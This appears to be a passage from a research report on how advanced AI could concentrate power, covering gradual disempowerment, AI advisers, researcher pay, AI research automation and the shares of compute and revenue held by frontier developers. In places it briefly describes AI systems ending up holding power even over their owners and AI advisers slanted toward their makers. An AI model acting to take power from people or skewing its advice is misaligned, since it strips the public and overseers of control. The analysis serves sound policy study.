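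A company might also gain power simply by growing. 80,000 Hours puts the world's spending on human labour at about $50 trillion a year, much of which might go to whoever owned the only AI able to replace that labour. A company or country that started with 60% of world output and grew by 20% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would have 99% after about 27 years. But 80,000 Hours points out that an actor trying to outgrow the world would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. No company today has even 1% of world output, and keeping the technology secret for 27 years would be hard because every other country would have reason to steal it.

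### Would governments still need their citizens?

People could lose influence without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) discuss how. The second title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments that depend on revenue from oil or minerals to neglect their populations. The argument has three premises.

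1. Governments and firms treat people well partly because they need their work, their taxes and their service as soldiers.
2. AI could supply these things, or the money to buy them, more cheaply.
3. The other reasons to treat people well, such as elections, laws and conscience, are too weak to hold by themselves.

It follows that people's interests will count for less as AI replaces people. In what 80,000 Hours calls gradual disempowerment, AI systems might end up with the power, so that even their owners lose it. This danger differs from concentration, though the same process could lead to either.

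The last premise is the doubtful one. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30%, and wages fall from two-thirds of income to one-third while profits make up the difference. If it taxes profits at the same rate, it collects as much as before and could pay the money out to people who have lost their jobs. However, more of the revenue would come from companies. A government can ignore a single worker who threatens to leave the country, but it may give way to one of five companies that together provide half its revenue. Redistribution would remain affordable, but it would depend on the government's willingness to confront those companies.

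The companies also depend on the public for land, electricity and permission to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The opponents had this leverage without withholding their labour, but it lasts only while companies want to build more and can't easily build elsewhere.

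Many governments that were autocratic when they found oil used the money to stay in power. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one as the state grew rich. If AI revenue works similarly, the danger is greatest where people already have few ways to remove their government. But oil never made a country's workers and soldiers unnecessary, as AI might, so the comparison may understate the danger.

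Elections could become too infrequent to keep up with technological change. If technology advanced ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a four-year term would contain as much change as forty years do now. They illustrate this by imagining the past century compressed into a decade, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. A legislature can meet more often and use AI to draft laws, but its members still need time to understand what they are voting on.

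Courts depend on other people to enforce their rulings. A judge can order a company to hand over its records, but an official has to collect them. If AI systems did the work of police and ministries, whether the order was carried out would depend on whose instructions those systems followed. A country that kept its courts but let one company or official control its enforcement systems would lose most of the benefit of having courts.

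### Advice from a few sources

Voters, journalists and legislators can resist a concentration of power only if they notice it. As events speed up and AI advice improves, they may come to rely on that advice to understand them. If a few firms supply the advice and it favours those firms, the public will be poorly informed about the companies it most needs to watch. 80,000 Hours thinks this bias could be deliberate or an accident of training. In its fictional scenario, the president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies, and citizens ask AI advisers built by those companies whether he is right.

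Dependence on AI advisers could weaken public judgment even if every adviser were honest. Suppose 1,001 voters choose between two policies, and each independently picks the better one 55% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the individual mistakes mostly cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785. If all the voters instead follow one AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, each voter judges better than before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. If they divide about equally among five such advisers that make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time.

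Real voters already share newspapers and party loyalties, so they start well below 99.9%. Still, the example shows why the number of independent advisers matters separately from their quality. Counting firms can overstate that number, because models from different firms may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data. Voters who still work things out for themselves can catch some of those mistakes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the term "enfeeblement" for the risk that people become dependent on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

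Competition provides some protection. If one firm's adviser praises its own products, rivals have an incentive to point this out, and customers can ask several systems the same question, including open-weight ones. Competition protects less against a slant that benefits all the firms, such as opposition to a tax on AI. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know how powerful AI persuasion will become, and that people's existing defences may already be quite good. It calls this the least studied of its routes to concentrated power.

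### From concentration to catastrophe

Even if all four arguments are partly right, the result may not be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three stages by which handing decisions to AI could permanently disempower people: they transfer important authority, lose meaningful influence over what happens, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Each stage needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is weak evidence of permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

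A lead in AI could give power to a few people or to the machines themselves. In the first case, at least five things must happen for lasting harm to follow. One group must get far ahead. It must turn that lead into control over a government or an economy, and the people and institutions that could stop it must fail to do so. The group must then use its control to harm or exclude most people, and the result must last.

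If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. But nobody has good estimates for the individual steps, and success at one could make the next much more likely. 80,000 Hours expects wealth, control of institutions and control of information to reinforce one another. For instance, a group that already owned the main source of public advice would find it easier to bypass courts and elections.

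The arguments cover harm and permanence in the least detail. 80,000 Hours argues that people willing to seize power are often cruel or selfish in other ways, and that rulers who no longer need anyone's support have no incentive to keep their promises. It also sees some reasons for hope, since AI might make everyone rich and rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents. The second reason assumes that rulers repress people only to protect themselves, and 80,000 Hours doubts this because some do it out of spite or fanaticism. Everyone else would also have no say, even if the ruler were kind.

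80,000 Hours argues that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, because strikes and uprisings would be useless against a fully automated economy and army, and AI could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. Both claims require nearly complete automation. With less, a regime would still need people who might stop cooperating. Pressure from foreign rivals has also helped bring down dictatorships, and a regime would have to dominate the whole world to be free of it.

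### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some concentration might prevent other disasters. In the earlier example, two developers each spend $6 billion on racing. A sole developer would have nobody to race, so it could spend $2 billion on careful work and keep $18 billion of the $20 billion that customers pay. Three firms can also agree on a safety rule and check each other's compliance more easily than thirty can. And if a single organisation holds a dangerous model, a thief can steal it from only one place. These advantages are strongest for abilities that help attackers much more than defenders.

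80,000 Hours argues that the contest to become the only developer could greatly raise the stakes and make powerful people more willing to gamble. Suppose skipping a month of safety tests raises a firm's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and the prize is a market worth $20 billion a year. If the winner keeps that market for one year, skipping the tests is worth $2 billion on average. If the winner keeps it for twenty years, skipping them is worth $40 billion. Contestants will risk more for power that lasts longer, and the losers may include governments with armies. Going from ten developers to two could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if going from two to one would end it.

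Restricting dangerous tools also keeps them from people who could use them for defense. A hospital without access to a model, for example, can't use it to find security holes in its own computer systems. 80,000 Hours favors sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors. It also warns that a check on one group can strengthen another. Close government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power, but might make it easier for a government official to do so.

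Contestants would take fewer risks if losing were less bad for them. An agreement could make it so by guaranteeing the losers a share of the income and continued access to the technology, provided that the contestants believed the winner would honour it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreements are feasible only if people make them before an intelligence explosion. Before then, each developer still has some chance of losing, and so has a reason to sign.

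## Labour records: how few people build the leading systems

The share of AI researchers in the United States who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper, by linking a database of academic papers to the US Census Bureau's quarterly earnings records, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs. This let them follow 42,000 people even after they stopped publishing, which isn't possible using papers alone.

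The 68% figure rests on broad definitions of "AI researcher" and "industry". An AI researcher is anyone who publishes most often in one of seven fields, including machine learning, computer vision and data science. Industry means every employer except universities, colleges and some training schools, so it includes hospitals and banks. The figure therefore describes a whole field and can't show how many people worked for frontier developers. The data also end three years before ChatGPT appeared, and before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

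The number of AI researchers the economists could identify in academia still tripled, from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020. In industry, the number grew more than sixfold, from about 3,500 to 22,500.

The pay gap between industry and academia widened most at the top. The threshold for the top 1% of earners among researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the academic threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures exclude unexercised stock options, so they probably understate the gap. The share of AI researchers under 40 who left academia also rose, from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

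After 2017, the growth in these departures was to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues interpret this as talent moving to dominant technology companies. But the age limit excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic. Google only met it in 2018, when it turned 20, which may account for some of the rise.

Academics who moved to industry also published much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with academics who moved to another university, so that both groups had changed jobs. Three years later, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the others. Their patents rose more than sixfold, though from a base of only 0.06 a year. Before moving, they had published less than the comparison group (2.1 papers a year against 3.4), but the two groups' output had followed similar trends. The moves took place between 2004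 and 2018, before laboratories became more secretive, so the drop may be steeper now. Outside scientists can check a method only if someone publishes it, so they can check less of a researcher's work after a move to industry.

### Counting staff at a frontier developer

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, citing the company's share-sale filing. It had about 2,300 at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), and fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Its revenue per employee is $6.6 million, about twice Meta's.

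This total is hard to compare with those of other developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI companies, points out that OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. A count of Google's AI division may also leave out people who work on AI products elsewhere in the company. Developers also differ in how much work they outsource. xAI advertises jobs for people who label training data, while other laboratories mostly contract that work out. A count of a few thousand employees therefore omits many of the people whose labour goes into a model, including everyone who makes the chips.

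Many of the 5,300 do not work on models. Technical employees made up 56% of Anthropic's staff, down from 61% a year earlier, according to an Anthropic Institute report described in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If that share held in September, about 3,000 people were technical employees, and some of them build products and internal tools. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that developers were advertising in early March.

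| Share of open jobs, March 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work | 31% | 28% |

Job adverts show whom a company wants to hire next, and one advert can lead to ten hires or none. Still, the adverts are consistent with Anthropic's own records, in which sales, finance and recruitment grew faster than technical work.

A much smaller group decides what to train a model to do, and its size can't be found in staff records because no job title corresponds to that decision. Observer listed 14 executives who were steering Anthropic in April 2026, and reported that all seven co-founders were still there. Two people on the list, Mike Krieger and Ben Mann, oversaw the limited release of the company's most advanced model. However, the list is a poor guide to who shapes training, because it includes the head of product, who may have little say in training,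 and probably leaves out researchers who choose the data and the rewards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, but does not say how many people do so.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, remarked on how accidentally a few people had come to lead these firms. Accident can't be the whole explanation, since Mann, for instance, had helped design GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. But the public had no say in choosing any of them, and skill at building a language model in 2020 is weak evidence of good judgement about who should have access to one in 2026.

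### Why star researchers earn so much

Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*). If pay like that reflected ability, a handful of people would be nearly irreplaceable, and the firm that employed them would be very hard for competitors to catch up with.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) offers another explanation, the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to very large differences in pay. The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a large market and buyers cannot make up for lower quality with greater quantity. A translator does not meet the first condition, because one person can translate only so much in a day. Usain Bolt met both at the 2012 Olympics, where he won the 100 metres by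 0.12 seconds in front of an enormous audience and no number of slower runners could have replaced him.

Epoch AI thinks AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same few models serve them all, so one good idea can reach all of them. Chips limit how many large experiments a developer can run, so two people with fairly good judgement about experiments cannot replace one with excellent judgement.

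Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and has enough spare chips for one more large experiment. Researcher A's experiment would raise revenue by 1.1%, or $220 million, and researcher B's by 1%, or $200 million, so choosing A is worth an extra $20 million. If B earns $1 million, competing developers could bid A's pay up to $21 million, and A would earn 21 times as much for being 10% better. If chips were plentiful and there were many researchers like B, a developer could get the same improvement by hiring a few more of them, and A would earn little more than $1.1 million.

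Factors other than ability also raise researchers' pay. A researcher who changes employer brings knowledge of experiments that the new employer would have to spend a lot to repeat. Many star researchers also manage teams, and competition between developers raises pay for anyone who might help them win. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers, so nobody can yet separate these causes. Very high pay may reflect large differences in ability, but it doesn't prove them.

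Sanders and Schneier argue that the firms believe an old software legend, the "10x engineer" who achieves ten times as much as colleagues. They cite a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger collaborations consistently had more impact. The study is a fair reason not to credit one person with a team's work, but it does not settle how much individuals matter, because a team of a hundred may still depend on one member's choice of experiment.

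Some of the largest fortunes reflect when employees joined more than how good they are at research. Shares made up about $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion that Anthropic spent on staff in its most recent reported quarter. At the price the company set for its public share sale, about 2,800 employees each held more than $10 million in shares, according to *Mỹ*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that relays CNN's reporting. Andrew Benson, whose firm tracks such holdings, told CNN that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 had probably done considerably better than a senior one who joined early in 2026.

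Shares may also affect how freely staff object to their employer's actions. Benson said that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would give up. That weakens the threat of resignation, which has traditionally been a check that large workforces provide. The effect could reverse once people can sell their shares, since someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to quit on principle.

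### Could AI make the circle smaller?

If AI systems did most of the research, a developer might need far fewer people. Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how much of its research AI does, the R&D Automation Index. The index runs from zero, where AI plays no part, to five, where it works without human involvement. At level three, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level four, "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level three, and none had reached level five.

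Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks that it sampled from internal records and messages in July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report. After Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so the records, the ratings and the result all came from Anthropic and its models.

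A steady improvement can also look sudden on a scale with steps. Suppose Claude could do 70% of every task in February and 80% in August, and the raters counted anything above 75% as "most". The index would jump from zero to 100%, although Claude's contribution had grown by only ten percentage points. The distortion in the real index is surely smaller, because it covers many kinds of task that cross the line at different times. Still, the rise from 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful or that it replaced a quarter of the researchers. Cheap agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) may lead staff to start work they would once have skipped.

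Spending on agents has accelerated similarly at OpenAI. By mid-August, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced OpenAI's chart, describes a median near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the researchers' spending has recently doubled roughly every month. This estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which allow a trend's growth rate to change at certain dates and estimate the rate before and after each change.

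OpenAI values the usage in these figures at the prices outside customers pay, which can be well above what it costs the company to run its own models. It also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model costs more to use than the one it replaced, some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more work. The growth can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to about $2.5 million per researcher per day.

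Both companies have reasons to shape these numbers. They sell coding agents, so they benefit when their own staff seem to find the agents indispensable, but they also benefit from playing down anything that would alarm regulators. OpenAI's data include some unflattering details. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

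So far, the number of people building the leading systems has grown. Anthropic's staff tripled in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, while employees' agents came to work about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research teams. Staff numbers probably grew because people who can direct agents well have become more valuable and the company can afford more of them. Anthropic has also described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to The Decoder's *anthropic says claude now writes over 90 of its code*. That would reduce the number of people building the leading systems even if the feedback in AI research never became self-sustaining, though a developer with 5,000 people might still choose to keep them all and attempt far more.

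The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires has already fallen from 27% to 9%, and about a third of its machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Two of the report's four authors are Anthropic economists, and a company past its start-up years might hire more experienced people anyway. But if other developers do the same, fewer people will learn how to train a frontier model by helping to do it, and universities can't easily replace that experience because they lack the chips. Hiring experienced people from rivals can make up one firm's shortfall, but it doesn't add to the industry's supply.

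## Market measurements: how computing power, revenue and the best models are divided

Most of the people who build the leading models run their experiments on chips owned by another company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so a list of the largest chip owners is quite different from a list of the largest users.

### Who owns the chips

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These five American companies are the largest of the data-centre owners known as hyperscalers. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

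These percentages are based on H100-equivalents, a common unit for comparing chips. A chip's rating is the number of simple (8-bit) operations it can theoretically do per second, divided by the number for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5. Real performance varies with the task, so two companies with equal totals may not get equal use out of their chips.

Nvidia doesn't publish a customer list, so the ownership figures are partly guesswork. It has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against their capital spending. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. By one estimate, more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, only about half a percent of the roughly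 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

The estimates also cast doubt on the claim by Stead and Hobbs that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing. Meta owned roughly a tenth, which leaves about 61% for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle combined.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

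| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s, so the estimate depends on which chips OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year resembled Nvidia's sales, after a delay of up to six months for installation. It repeats the calculation many times, using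 different plausible values for the delay, the rounding and the power that supporting equipment uses. The median is the middle result, and the interval contains 90% of the results. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and the market price of renting chips, gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s.

The evidence on Anthropic's capacity is weaker because it comes from a competitor. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking well ahead, so Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 gigawatts would be 74% of OpenAI's capacity. The difference may be because Anthropic paid less for chips that Amazon and Google design themselves, or because it added most of its capacity late in the year. One Amazon site in Indiana,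 apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is at least plausible.

It is hard to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's computing goes to frontier AI. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs some of Google's own Gemini models for them. Google doesn't publish how the rest is split between Google DeepMind and other uses, such as recommendation systems. OpenAI's narrow lead over Google DeepMind in the table is well within the margin of error.

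Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's computing power depends on how many of the 20 million sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. It concludes that the five probably used less than half, although the six-month delay would put their share at 51%. The rest of the computing power went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for everything from biology to choosing which posts people see on Instagram.

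### A concentration index, calculated twice

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market in which one firm has 70% and three have 10% each scores 5,200. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

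For the five developers the calculation is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,220

Nearly all of the 2,220 comes from counting only five firms, because five firms score at least 2,000 even if they divide the total equally. The same developers contribute far fewer points if the total is all the world's AI computing.

| What counts as the total | The five's share | Points from the five |
|---|---|---|
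| The five developers' own use | 100% | 2,220 |
| 12 million running worldwide | 51% | 580 |
| 16 million running worldwide | 38% | 330 |
| 20 million sold worldwide | 31% | 210 |

Other users would raise the lower figures, though perhaps not by much. In the 16-million case, if ten equal users shared everything the five didn't use, they would add about 380 points, for a total near 700.

The right total depends on which other chips could be used to compete with the developers. Chips that recommend videos don't help an outside firm train a frontier model, so the world total makes the frontier look more open than it is. But their owner can switch them to frontier AI, which gives it a substantial reserve that OpenAI doesn't have in chips it doesn't own. By outside estimates, Meta divided its computing power about equally between recommendation and frontier AI in mid-2025, and it may since have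 moved a good deal more to frontier AI.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Google holds 25% of all chips sold and Meta about 10%. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle divide the hyperscalers' remaining 36% as equally as possible, the five owners contribute at least 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The five developers contribute 210 on the same basis. An owner can raise prices or favour its own laboratory, while the developer renting the chips decides what to train. A chip shortage strengthens the owner's position. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to supply it three- or fourfold.

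None of these figures is a market share in the usual sense, because developers buy computing and can use many chips while selling very little. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, for example, went to research and training, from which it had not yet earned anything.

The figures also go out of date quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. If nothing else had changed since December, moving those 300,000 from xAI to Anthropic would raise the index among the five from 2,220 to about 2,360. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's custom chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

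OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. They could hardly keep up that pace much longer, since they could then grow only as fast as chip production.

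Spending figures from 2026 are consistent with the first part of that path. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings that year. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that this spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so even the owners of the computing power would have to draw on savings or borrow.

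### Who gets the revenue

Revenue comes closer to measuring market share. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at $65 billion by the end of July. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is far higher than the past year's revenue when a company is growing this fast.

The two companies also count revenue from cloud sales differently. When a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists Amazon's cut as a cost. When a customer paid Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model, OpenAI recorded only its $20 share, and since April 2026 it has received no share of those sales. This difference inflates Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic would probably be ahead without it. In 2025, cloud platforms accounted for 20% to 25% of Anthropic's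 revenue from running its models. If they still accounted for a quarter and Anthropic recorded only a fifth of that money, its run rate would fall from $65 billion to $52 billion, which is still higher than OpenAI's.

You and Bye cite estimates that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June and was approaching $200 billion by August. The two companies' $105 billion was therefore between 53% and 60% of the total. Their shares alone contribute about 1,460 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index if the total is $200 billion and 1,900 if it is $175 billion, and the American agencies' threshold falls between these two figures. Revenue is clearly more concentrated than computing, although the total covers products that don't really compete with one another, such as image generators and coding agents.

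Among independent developers, revenue drops very steeply after OpenAI and Anthropic. You and Bye report that every other firm devoted to building models was earning less than $1 billion a year at the last count, in late 2025 or 2026. DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). That is about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in six hours, yet investors were discussing valuing DeepSeek at $74 billion. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

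A model can be widely used even if its developer earns little from it. Anyone can run an open-weight DeepSeek model on rented chips without paying DeepSeek, so some of the money goes to whoever rents out the chips, and some of the benefit isn't recorded as revenue by anyone. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) cites a Mozilla executive who said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Revenue shares therefore show who gets paid for AI, but they exaggerate how much users depend on two suppliers.

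The leading companies' combined revenue is only about a thousandth of the world economy. You and Bye calculate that this revenue would match the world economy after about six years of tripling annually, though they call this arithmetic very naive. Still, six years is short enough that any sign of slowing growth would be important evidence about how much economic power these companies can acquire.

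### First place keeps changing

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Epoch AI found that their median stay at the top was about seven weeks and the longest was 98 days. Before them, GPT-4 had led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. If a few firms had already locked in their advantage, the same model, or at least the same company, would stay on top for a long time.

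*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times" and takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. It counts changes of model, including those from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI led for 194 days without a break from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then, from December, with o1. In 2025 it led for more than five months with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. Of the six longest stays in first place since March 2023, OpenAI had five and Anthropic had one.

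The ranking also counts any improvement, however small. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.29 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was second with 161.00. Each score's uncertainty range was more than 11 points wide, so we can't tell from them which model was better.

When Epoch AI recalculates the index, the model that ranked first at a past date can change. In the data from late May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 points, which would have put it ahead of every model released before it. In the June data, it scored 155.1, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out two weeks before it.

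Even after these corrections, the top of the ranking is contested. No company has kept a lead like GPT-4's, and a customer who dislikes one leading supplier can usually find a nearly equal model at another. But very few companies compete at this level, and they could all be pulling away from everyone else even as they overtake one another. Whether they are depends on how far behind the other companies are.

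### How far behind the followers are

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. These figures don't suggest that closed models are pulling far ahead or that open models are catching up.

The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the latest date at which the leading model was not clearly better. It recalculated both models' scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of these comparisons. If the open model must instead have the higher central score, the lag grows to six months.

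The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective training compute adds 4.5 points, so the gap corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute. The true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to tests they can see.

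Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in cyber security, where a lead could be particularly dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

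CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This fits AISI's result, because the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the newest models have just improved sharply. AISI recorded such an improvement in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in cyber ability since its testing began.

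The open-weight gap is also largely a gap between the United States and China. Four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model to lead its index was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

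Seven months is a surprisingly small gap for companies with about 5% of the world's chips. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that it was trained with about a seventh of the compute. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, but the comparison fits the theory that followers can reproduce last year's results with much less compute. It also means that control of chips is a poor measure of how long a capability stays exclusive.

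Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on important tests, which Axios takes as evidence of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But general test scores don't refute a claim about cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap is at the short end of Amodei's range.

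### Models that outsiders cannot rank

Chips and revenue are concentrated, while first place among models is contested, but the ranking covers only models with enough published test results. Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, profit or competitive reasons. Its June data list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, although AISI had already found the model exceptional at cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro therefore ranked first among the models Epoch AI could score, but a better model may have existed.

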